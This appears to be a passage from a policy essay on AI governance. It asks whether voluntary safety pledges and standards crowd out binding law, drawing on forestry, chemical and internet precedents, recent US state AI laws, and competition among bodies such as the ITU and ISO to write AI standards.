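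The team also found that telling people about the nudge's limits could prevent the drop in support for the tax. In a later experiment, 70% supported the tax when they considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When people read beforehand that the nudge would have only a small effect, 72% supported the tax, and support for the nudge did not fall measurably. A standards committee could do something similar by stating on the first page of an AI management standard that a certificate does not show that a model is safe.

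Other results are less consistent. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* found, in an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, that a reminder about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy. But *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that reflecting on one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for policy and could increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that individuals, not industry, would bear the policy's costs. An AI safety law would put most of its direct costs on developers, so this kind of crowding out should be weaker for AI than for a carbon tax.

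In two studies, news that companies were changing their practices could raise rather than reduce support for a law requiring the same change, although the effect depended on people's politics. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* adds that crowding out can sometimes benefit society because self-regulation can cost less to run, but notes that this benefit depends on companies doing what they claim.

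Effects measured minutes after a prompt may not last. Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026) reports on a survey that followed almost 2,800 Australians between 2021 and 2024. People who did more for the climate at home were also more politically active, but when someone's personal efforts increased, their support for climate policy was no higher or lower the next year. The researchers concluded that both kinds of action came from values people already held. If so, a one-time survey would have looked like evidence of crowding in.

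Survey answers affect governments only through elections, parties and lobbying. A 15-point drop in support can decide the outcome if it is from 60% to 45%, but matters much less if it is from 80% to 65%. American opinion on AI is closer to the second case. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety even if development slowed down. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so a lack of public demand can't be the main obstacle. Officials' responses are better evidence, but even officials don't face pressure from lobbyists or voters when they answer a survey.

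### Certified wood after the Rio summit

At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, governments failed to agree on a forest treaty and adopted a non-binding statement of principles instead. Malaysia, India and other developing countries saw a treaty as a threat to their control over their forests. In October 1993, environmental groups, timber traders and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). It sets standards for managing forests, and owners who pass an audit can put its label on their wood.

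The FSC was founded after the treaty failed at Rio, but it wasn't purely a reaction to that failure. Its founders had begun meeting in 1990, and by then the Rainforest Alliance, an American non-profit, had already started certifying forests. But the treaty's opponents were defending their sovereignty and would probably have rejected a treaty even if certification hadn't existed.

The reason binding rules failed is clearer in Austria, where trade pressure defeated a labelling law. In 1992 Austria passed a law requiring labels on tropical timber. Malaysia and Indonesia objected that this discriminated against their exports, and Austria soon dropped the requirement. It then helped to fund the FSC's voluntary scheme instead.

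Binding rules on timber did come later. The United States banned trade in illegally harvested wood in 2008, the EU adopted a similar law in 2010, and Australia followed in 2012. These laws are less demanding than the FSC's standards, because loggers can obey their own country's law and still manage a forest badly. Companies importing wood into the EU could use certification as evidence when they checked their suppliers, but certification did not prove the wood was legal.

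Rich importing countries where certification was popular legislated first, whereas one would expect them to legislate last if certification had satisfied the demand for law. Part of the American timber industry supported the 2008 law because cheap illegal wood undercut its prices, which broadly fits the argument that standards are a step towards law. The comparison isn't conclusive, since voters who care about forests could have caused both the labels and the laws, and certification might have delayed the laws by some years. There is still no global forest treaty. Certified forests make up roughly a tenth of the world's total and are mostly in Europe and North America, although the campaign began over the destruction of tropical forests.

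### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes, and in 1988 the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. In its early years the programme did not require independent audits, and the association did not expel members that broke the codes.

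In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with non-members from 1987 to 1996. The industry as a whole was reducing its toxic emissions, but members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. This is possibly because poor performers could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for improvements. The comparison could miss a benefit if the programme also encouraged non-members to improve.

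Later research by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found more mixed results. Members' plants produced about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme, but they had about three fewer accidents per 100 plants each year. Accidents are expensive and make headlines, while routine pollution does less damage to a company's reputation. A voluntary AI programme might similarly reduce embarrassing failures more than risks that customers never see.

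King and Lenox could make their comparison only because Congress had passed a law in 1986 requiring factories to report toxic releases. This binding rule let outsiders check the voluntary programme, though it did not limit how much factories could emit.

Responsible Care did not stop Congress from ordering new rules on chemical accidents in 1990. The dispute over protecting chemical plants from terrorism is better evidence of crowding out. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Jon Corzine proposed binding security rules for the plants. The industry adopted its own security code in June 2002, and a Senate committee unanimously approved Corzine's bill the next month. Chemical companies lobbied against the bill, partly because it would have pushed them towards safer chemicals and processes, and it never became law. The federal government issued security rules for chemical plants in 2007.

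If the bill would have brought rules into force in 2003, a year after the industry adopted its code, the delay was about four years. By the formula above, the code would have had to provide 80% of the law's protection to make up for that delay. This assumes the code caused the whole delay, which is unlikely, because the industry would have fought the bill even without a code. It would, however, have had less to offer senators who wanted to be seen doing something.

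### Private guards and a draft treaty

In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. A year later, 17 states endorsed the Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had prepared. It summarises the duties states already have when they hire, host or register private military and security companies, and lists good practices, but it creates no new legal obligations.

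The document led to more specific rules. In November 2010, 58 companies signed an international code of conduct, and in 2013 companies, governments and civil-society groups set up an association to oversee it. An American standard for security companies followed in 2012, and in 2015 ISO published ISO 18788, a management-system standard for private security operations. Companies had a commercial reason to follow these rules because large customers, such as the US Defense Department, wrote standards into their contracts. A company that guards mines may be able to ignore such terms, unlike one that guards embassies.

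Meanwhile, a group of UN experts had drafted a binding convention. In October 2010, the UN Human Rights Council voted 32 to 12 to set up talks on the subject, with the United States and the United Kingdom among the opponents. The talks have continued under different mandates but not produced a treaty. Western governments have pointed to the Montreux Document and the code of conduct as a better approach, as the crowding-out argument would predict.

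However, the United States and the United Kingdom had stayed out of the UN's 1989 convention against mercenaries long before Montreux existed, and both were major customers for private guards. They would probably have opposed the new convention anyway, and Montreux mostly gave them a more respectable way to do so. Without Montreux, the likely result would have been a treaty that lacked the most important countries, and no company code or ISO standard.

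### How company practice became AI law

Voluntary rules on AI have turned into law unusually quickly. In July 2023, seven companies pledged at the White House to test their models before release. They said they intended to keep the pledges until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Three months later, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

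The practice of publishing safety frameworks proved more durable. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to its models' dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice to other companies. The EU then included such frameworks in its Code of Practice, and California made them a legal requirement in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

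Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to explain how they take account of national and international standards and industry practice. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers.

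| Practice | EU Code of Practice | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer sends it to the AI Office | The developer publishes it |
| Serious incidents | The developer reports them to the authorities | The developer reports them within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Outside evaluation | Normally required, with exceptions | The developer discloses how far outsiders took part |
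| Unacceptable risk | The developer does not proceed, but it proposes the criteria | No general duty to stop |

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". This is the crowding-out argument applied to a law instead of to voluntary measures. SB 53, which he signed a year later, stayed much closer to what leading companies were already doing.

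New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the text closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Companies' existing practices helped both governors to sign a law, but may also have limited what the laws required. The voluntary frameworks helped produce a useful law if the alternative to SB 53 was no law at all, but they may have crowded out a stronger one if continued pressure would eventually have produced something like SB 1047. Tougher laws were a realistic possibility, since SB 1047 lacked only the governor's signature and New York's stronger bill had passed both chambers. But industry opposition and the governors' fear of driving companies away would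 have existed even without the frameworks.

### A weaker pledge and an accord without a law

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it had warned that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes unless the law required all of them to be transparent.

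SB 53 did not prevent the change, because a developer may alter its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes a developer keep the promises in its current framework, but the developer can replace them with weaker ones. California's law therefore has the same drawback as a law that cites the latest edition of a standard, except that the developer writes the new edition itself.

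On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Its effect will depend largely on whether the auditors judge a company's procedures or only check that staff follow them.

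Although the accord looks like a pledge in place of a law, it can't have caused Trump to reject binding rules, because he had done so two weeks before it existed. On 9 September, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). By 14 September, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. The accord could still affect Congress, where opponents of a law can now cite an agreement that includes most of the leading American developers. Malhotra and colleagues' findings suggest that such broad participation would make the accord more persuasive.

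Some AI companies, as well as their critics, support binding rules. Anthropic backed California's law, and OpenAI has asked for a national one. In the UK, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill in September 2026, but the government's AI update that month listed no bill on frontier models. Trump, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have opposed strict rules. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047. Opponents argue that strict rules would slow innovation, burden smaller developers and help China catch up.

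A company can ask for a binding rule to avoid a stricter one. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, along with relief from state AI laws. That August, it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. These proposals are much better evidence of an attempt at crowding out than the White House accord, because OpenAI explicitly offered one set of commitments in exchange for relief from another. California did not grant the general exemption. OpenAI's request to California was partly reasonable, since duplicate paperwork costs money without making a model safer, and the Code is part of a binding European system.

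### Which steps hold for AI

The AI record best supports the claim that voluntary rules protect people less than enforceable ones. Eight Seoul signatories had no safety framework a month after the deadline, and Anthropic could weaken its pledge under competitive pressure. Even a modest law like California's adds a penalty, because the state can fine a company that breaks its published framework, while nobody can fine one for ignoring the Seoul commitments.

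The evidence that pledges reduce public demand for law is much weaker. Americans strongly favored AI safety rules in 2025, two years after the first White House pledges. The pledges may have kept that support from growing further, but they clearly did not satisfy most people. The experiments raise more concern about officials and legislators, who decide how strict a law should be and may settle for writing existing practice into it.

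For governments, the evidence is mixed. Voluntary frameworks came before laws in California, New York and the EU, so pledges do not always prevent legislation. It is more plausible that they weaken it, especially in the two American states, where stronger bills gave way to versions closer to industry practice. A good test would be whether bills on AI risks that companies already address voluntarily lose more of their content between introduction and signature than bills on other AI risks.

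Legislators can reduce the danger that voluntary rules will crowd out binding ones without discouraging the voluntary rules. They can require companies to disclose enough for outsiders to check a pledge, as American law did for toxic emissions, and can set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. Companies that want to show they aren't trying to avoid a law can make their pledges expire when one takes effect, as the seven companies did in 2023.

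## When several bodies claim the same ground

A government that dislikes the rules one body is likely to write can take the subject to another. Political scientists call this forum shopping. The United States and the European Union did it over genetically modified food, when the United States preferred the WTO and the EU preferred a biosafety protocol. A government that wants a standard for testing AI models has at least as much choice, and each forum gives power to different people. Governments decide in the ITU, national standards bodies vote in ISO and IEC, and a group of allies can exclude its rivals.

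A shared standard is a common good because one country's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's, and test results become more useful as more countries produce them the same way. It is also worth competing to write, because whoever wrote the winning draft already has products, tools and staff that fit it, while everyone else has to pay to adapt.

### Two blocs and two forums

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that in many disputes over communications, states wanted a common arrangement but disagreed about which one. Game theorists call this problem the "battle of the sexes", after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

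Here is a version with invented payoffs, in which the first number in each cell is bloc A's and the second is bloc B's:

| | B goes to A's favourite forum | B goes to its own favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to its own favourite** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to B's favourite forum** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose neither bloc knows what the other will do. In the game's symmetrical equilibrium, each goes to its own favourite with probability 3/5. If B does so, A can expect 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from its own favourite and 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from B's, so it has no reason to change its plan. The same holds for B. The probability that they meet is 3/5 × 2/5 + 2/5 × 3/5 = 12/25, or 48%. Each expects 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get if both went to the other's favourite.

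Leaders could solve this at a summit by announcing that both blocs will use A's forum. B would then gain nothing by breaking its word, because it would be alone in its own forum and get 0. The agreement needs no inspectors or penalties, so even a non-binding declaration would work, provided it names the forum. Leaders could also split the benefits by giving each forum one of two equally important subjects, so that each bloc gets an average of 2.5 per subject.

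This changes if a bloc can do well alone. Suppose A gets 2.2 by staying in its favourite forum without B, perhaps because its home market is large, while B still gets nothing alone. A will stay there whatever B does, and B will follow because 2 is better than 0. Krasner stressed this kind of power. Strong states can decide who takes part, move first, or change what others gain and lose by refusing.

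If each bloc gets 2.2 by working alone, both will do so. Dividing the subjects between their forums would still give each bloc a higher average, 2.5, but a bloc gets only 2 on the subject assigned to the other's forum and is tempted to work alone on it. An announcement is then no longer enough, and the blocs would need a way to punish a breach, such as ending the whole bargain.

Krasner's cases fit this pattern. Strong states could broadcast across borders or photograph other countries from space without anyone's help, and no common regime developed for either. But they had to bargain over radio frequencies, because even a weak state can interfere with its neighbours' signals.

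### The official protocols and the ones people used

In the 1980s, governments tried to choose a forum for computer networking standards. ISO had begun work in the late 1970s on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), an official family of protocols (the rules computers follow to exchange data). ISO and the ITU's standards arm published the basic design in 1984. Meanwhile, researchers funded by the US Defense Department had developed a rival family, TCP/IP, and run their own network on it since January 1983.

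Most governments backed OSI. The European Community told public bodies to refer to international standards when they bought computer systems, and from August 1990 American federal agencies had to ask for OSI in new networks. But users chose TCP/IP, which already worked, came with a popular version of Unix, and let engineers improve it as they went along. OSI products were late, complicated and expensive. In 1995 the American government dropped its requirement.

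Both markets and governments contributed to this outcome, since American public money paid for TCP/IP and for the university network that spread it. Part of the official work also survives in X.509, an ITU and ISO certificate format that web browsers still use to check that they have reached the right site.

The payoff table leaves out the people who have to use the standard, and they decided the outcome. Governments can agree on a forum, but the agreement achieves little if a working alternative spreads while the committee is still drafting. Similarly, if developers and government institutes all run the same AI evaluation software, its default settings may become the standard in practice before ISO or the ITU finishes a formal one.

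### From Tunis to Dubai

By 2003 governments were arguing about who should control internet names and addresses. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit in California, coordinated these names and addresses under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. At the World Summit on the Information Society, which the ITU organised in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005, China, Brazil and other countries pressed for governments to share control, but the United States refused.

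The compromise in Tunis left ICANN's work alone and created the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners can discuss any issue but cannot make decisions. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* explains that the forum had a temporary mandate, which the UN renewed in 2010 and 2015 and has now made permanent.

The United States let its contract with ICANN lapse in 2016 and passed oversight to a community of companies, engineers, governments and users. It had called its role temporary as early as 1998, so the summit was only part of the cause. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance probably did more than the summit to speed up the change.

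The next dispute was over the ITU's own treaty. In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, which dated from 1988 and mostly concerned telephone traffic. Some states wanted the treaty to cover the internet. The final text included vague articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and was accompanied by a non-binding resolution on the ITU's role in the internet's growth. Eighty-nine states signed and 55 did not, including the United States, the United Kingdom and most of Europe. The new text took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted it, while the old one still applied to the rest.

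| Political process | What it changed | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Government backing for OSI, 1980s to 1995 | Public purchasing rules | Engineers' work on TCP/IP |
| World Summit, 2003 to 2005 | A permanent place to talk, and more pressure on American oversight of ICANN | ICANN's job and the protocols |
| Dubai conference, 2012 | Treaty rules for some states | ICANN, and how engineers write internet standards |

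The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TCP/IP, kept its procedures through all this. Anyone can join its discussions for free and can read and use the results. Its independence owed a good deal to timing. By the time most governments cared about the internet, billions of dollars' worth of equipment depended on the IETF's protocols, so a government that imposed different ones would have cut off its own companies. That dependence protected the IETF, and no AI safety standard has similar protection.

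The Dubai split still limits what the ITU can do. In its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), the Internet Society opposes another conference on the regulations because it could revive the "divisive 2012 split outcome". The Internet Society is a non-profit that has long defended the IETF's way of working, so it has a stake in whether another conference is held. But the failed attempt to agree on one forum evidently left some participants unwilling to try again 14 years later.

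### One list of standards, many authors

The main AI standards bodies cooperate more than the internet's history might suggest. In July 2025 the ITU, ISO and IEC launched a shared database of AI standards with the IEEE, the IETF and the UK's AI Standards Hub. They had built it in less than a year, after governments called for one in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024. According to Digital Watch, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said at the launch that the number of standards often confused governments and companies, and that some standards might overlap or be unfit for purpose. By March 2026 the database listed over 800 items, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026).

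A common database lets people see duplication but gives nobody the authority to stop it. The bodies that supply the entries formed a steering committee to look after it, but no member can tell another to drop a project. At the launch, ISO's president also announced an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. Regular meetings like that help committees hear about each other's plans early, but they don't settle who should write a standard that two bodies both want.

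The totals exaggerate the overlap. The ITU counts over 470 AI standards and related publications of its own, including unfinished ones, but much of the work it describes has little to do with frontier safety, such as managing mobile networks, predicting the quality of phone calls and monitoring the radio spectrum. The ITU and ISO/IEC also jointly wrote JPEG AI, an image-compression standard. Cooperation was easier there because incompatible image files would inconvenience every company involved.

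Testing frontier models is harder to divide between bodies, and in July 2026 two groups were working on it at once. The government evaluators' network, to which China does not belong, had just finished its guidance on methods. At the ITU's annual AI summit in Geneva, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own initiative. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as asking organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks. The ITU had already adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, F.748.44, in March 2025.

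Both groups want comparable results, but they could define comparability differently. A developer might then pass one group's test for a dangerous ability and fail the other's test for the same ability.

Stokel-Walker (2026) argues in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that China has recognised the value of these committees and other countries have not. He cites Arnaud Taddei, an executive at the American company Broadcom who chairs the ITU's security study group. At the Geneva summit, Taddei complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese friends "have planned it, they have organized themselves". New ITU groups cover robots and other AI with a physical body, under Chinese leadership, and the identity of AI agents, with backing from Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments.

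Heavy Chinese participation doesn't prove that the resulting standards are bad, or even that they favour China. Western companies could send more people too. The backing for the group on agents also shows that the camps sometimes work together. APT's *New Res (AI)*, an Asia-Pacific proposal for an ITU resolution on standards for AI safety and trustworthiness, is another example. Its lead contact was from China, with help from people from India, Malaysia and Iran.

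### What Doha decided about AI

The ITU's member states meet every four years in a Plenipotentiary Conference, which sets the organisation's budget, leaders and priorities. The latest ran from 9 to 27 November 2026 in Doha. Three earlier ITU conferences, in Bucharest in 2022, New Delhi in 2024 and Baku in 2025, had already given it mandates to work on AI, and its secretary-general had asked for more money for that work. The open question was how much further the ITU should go. The Internet Society wanted AI studies to stay within the ITU's technical remit and not duplicate other bodies' work.

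Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes the result as an agreement to expand the ITU's work on AI. In the ITU's own, more modest summary, published by IT-Online, delegates agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use" of AI, to support international AI standards and good practice for more efficient and resilient communications technology, and to help developing countries acquire skills. The summary does not mention frontier models, risk thresholds or dangerous abilities.

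Going by that summary, Doha strengthened the ITU's claim to AI in telecommunications but did not make it the main body for AI safety. The exact wording of the resolutions could matter a lot, because a phrase such as "AI security" can justify new projects for four years. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 of the 179 states present signed the Final Acts, and that only authorised ITU users can open the provisional text. The IETF, by contrast, publishes its drafts while people are still debating them.

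Governments also revisited the old quarrel. Just before the conference, a group of African states proposed changing how the ITU reviews its telecommunication regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals would have reopened treaty talks or ended the review. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what became of these proposals.

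### American and Chinese clubs

China wants a new organisation as well as influence in existing ones. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, Tanner and colleagues report. Chinese officials present it as a place to deepen cooperation on innovation, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. It is unclear whether it will write standards of its own. It could simply help members adopt ITU or ISO standards, which would spread those standards without creating competing ones.

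The United States rejects global AI governance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country opposed any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, and Trump said the same a year later. In December 2025 the United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by June 2026. That month, 35 countries, including the United States, signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

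But American officials take part in a lot of technical work. The United States belongs to the evaluators' network, its national standards body runs the secretariat of ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee, and it sent working-level officials to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American, and member states re-elected her in Doha with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026).

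The two positions are consistent if Washington objects mainly to bodies that might bind it. It can ignore a voluntary standard it dislikes, and American companies gain from one that suits them. The weakness in this approach is domestic. Tanner and colleagues explain that an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release, but puts the Treasury and the security agencies in charge. NIST, which represents American expertise in most standards work, has only a consultative role. If the security agencies develop their own classified tests, NIST will have less to offer an international committee.

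In the terms of the game, both countries probably get more than 2 by keeping to their own forums on the subjects they care about most. Each has leading developers, a huge market and a set of friendly governments. A summit can't move them into one forum on risk limits just by naming it. It could more easily do so on vocabulary and report formats, because neither country gains much from having its own, and both already vote in ISO and IEC's subcommittee. The two countries shared the roles when that committee began. The Americans got the secretariat, the first meeting was in Beijing in 2018, and the first chairman worked for Huawei.

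allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron, in a video message to a UN summit in November 2026, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders backed the Call by then. If staying out meant losing European customers, companies would gain less from going it alone, and some reluctant ones would sign. But France can't close the EU's market by itself, and the Paris Call's principles are so loosely worded that they would be hard to apply as a condition of market access.

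### The Bridgetown framework as a live test

The summit that heard Macron's message took place in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. Its hosts, UN secretary-general António Guterres and Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley, called on governments to "begin discussions" on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, which countries would use to build up their own safety institutions. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes Gill's description of the framework before the summit: "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts.

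NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide that groups an organisation's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 23894 appeared the next month and covers much of the same material, and ISO/IEC 42001 adds requirements that an auditor can check. A fourth general guide to managing AI risk in a company would mostly duplicate these three.

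However, those three documents are for organisations, and the Bridgetown framework is for governments. A company can learn from NIST how to keep a record of its risks. A finance ministry that wants to know whether to trust a foreign model, or whom to call after an AI-assisted attack on its banks, will find much less there. The elements in Guterres's call differ a lot in how much already exists:

| Element of the call | What exists already | What a UN framework could add |
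|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | NIST and ISO/IEC guides for organisations | A short list of those worth using |
| Common approaches to testing | The evaluators' guidance, the ITU's benchmarking standard | A way to compare results from both |
| Safeguards and standards | Hundreds of standards, no common risk limit for frontier models | A request to a named body to fill a gap |
| Basic transparency | The OECD's questionnaire, laws in California and the EU | A minimum that every developer reports |
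| Independent evaluation and oversight | Rules for auditors of management systems, a few government institutes | Recognition of evaluators across borders |
| Support for all countries | A UN-supported network of training centres | Money and staff |

The framework would therefore be most useful in the lower rows and most likely to duplicate existing texts in the top row. It could do harm in the second row if UN officials wrote another test method instead of connecting the two that exist. Guterres seems aware of this danger; WAM (2026) reports that he did not want a one-size-fits-all model and spoke of making national approaches compatible through "comparable assessments and common terminology". ISO/IEC 22989 already offers the terminology, so it will be easy to check whether the framework's drafters are building on existing work by seeing whether their first draft cites the ISO/IEC definitions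 or has a long glossary of its own.

They would still have to choose whose documents to cite. NIST's framework is free and well known, and the United States would find it harder to object to its own agency's text. But the United States can also change that text on its own. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. If a UN framework cited "the latest edition", one government could rewrite part of the UN framework. China, Barbados and the United States can all take part in ISO, at least formally, but ISO sells its standards, which is awkward for a framework meant for poor countries. The UN could ask ISO and IEC to make the few standards it cites free to read.

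The larger risk is that nothing gets written, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and the Bridgetown call names no drafting body and sets no date. The UN's Global Dialogue is the obvious place to continue, but it has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Some observers found the discussion at the first session abstract and the way forward unclear, according to Tanner and colleagues.

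### Seats, votes and people to fill them

Mottley complained in Bridgetown that small states often get no chance to contribute to "the rules that affect them", and attendance records support her. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Poorer states also have different priorities. In the consultations before that meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum with few poor members is therefore likely to set a different and less legitimate agenda.

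A country has much less influence when it votes on a finished draft than when it helps write it, so formal membership is only part of the problem. ISO's president said in 2025 that a third of the AI subcommittee's members came from developing countries, and the ITU gives every state a vote, but drafting also takes expert time. If following one standards committee properly takes a fifth of an expert's working time, a ministry with a single AI specialist can follow five committees only if she does nothing else. A World Bank figure cited by Global Issues gives some idea of the gap between countries. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six.

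Forum shopping puts small countries at a further disadvantage. A large country can send delegates to a new club of countries, a UN dialogue and three standards bodies in the same month, while a small one has to guess which of them will matter. If it guesses wrong, it has an equal vote in a body whose decisions nobody uses.

Civil society has a different complaint, because more money would not give it a vote. Non-governmental organisations attend ITU Plenipotentiaries as observers. In July 2026 the ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission of heads of state, UN leaders and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker reports that an open letter protested the absence of civil-society and academic members. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, argued that organisations working with vulnerable people hear first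 about AI's abuses.

The exclusion affects standards less than it seems to, since the commission is supposed to widen access and can't make rules. The study groups where companies write the tests deserve more of the critics' attention. Those groups could also draw on what small countries know. Models can be less safe in languages from Africa and the Caribbean, and people who speak those languages are best placed to find out how. A standards committee that paid for safety tests in these languages would get evidence that large developers are unlikely to collect unprompted.

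### Why one forum might be worse

There are good reasons to keep several AI standards bodies instead of creating a single world body. If one body is slow, or one country blocks it, the others can carry on. Rival bodies can also try different methods when nobody knows which is best, as with tests for dangerous abilities. In 1985, a single forum would probably have chosen the OSI networking protocols over TCP/IP, which the internet now uses.

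A second forum provides a backup if the first fails, but it also splits a scarce pool of experts, which lowers each forum's chances. Suppose one forum with all the experts has a 40% chance of producing a good test standard within three years. If two independent forums each kept that chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If splitting the experts lowers each forum's chance to 30%, the combined chance is still 51%, but at 20% it is only 36%, worse than a single forum. The break-even point is about 22.5% per forum.

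This calculation favours several forums only if one success is enough. If two forums succeed with incompatible tests, somebody has to translate between them. NIST has published tables that match parts of its framework to ISO/IEC standards, and such tables take far less work than merging the documents. They work well for management duties, where two documents may require the same record in different words, but badly for tests, because a model's score depends on the test method.

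Companies can shop for forums too. A developer that can choose which standard to follow will tend to pick the cheapest, and two committees competing for users may each be tempted to require less. The danger is small for a vocabulary, since every version costs a company about the same to use, but much greater for a performance standard. A government that accepts more than one test can limit the damage by requiring developers to pass all of them, or by publishing all the results before it decides which test counts.
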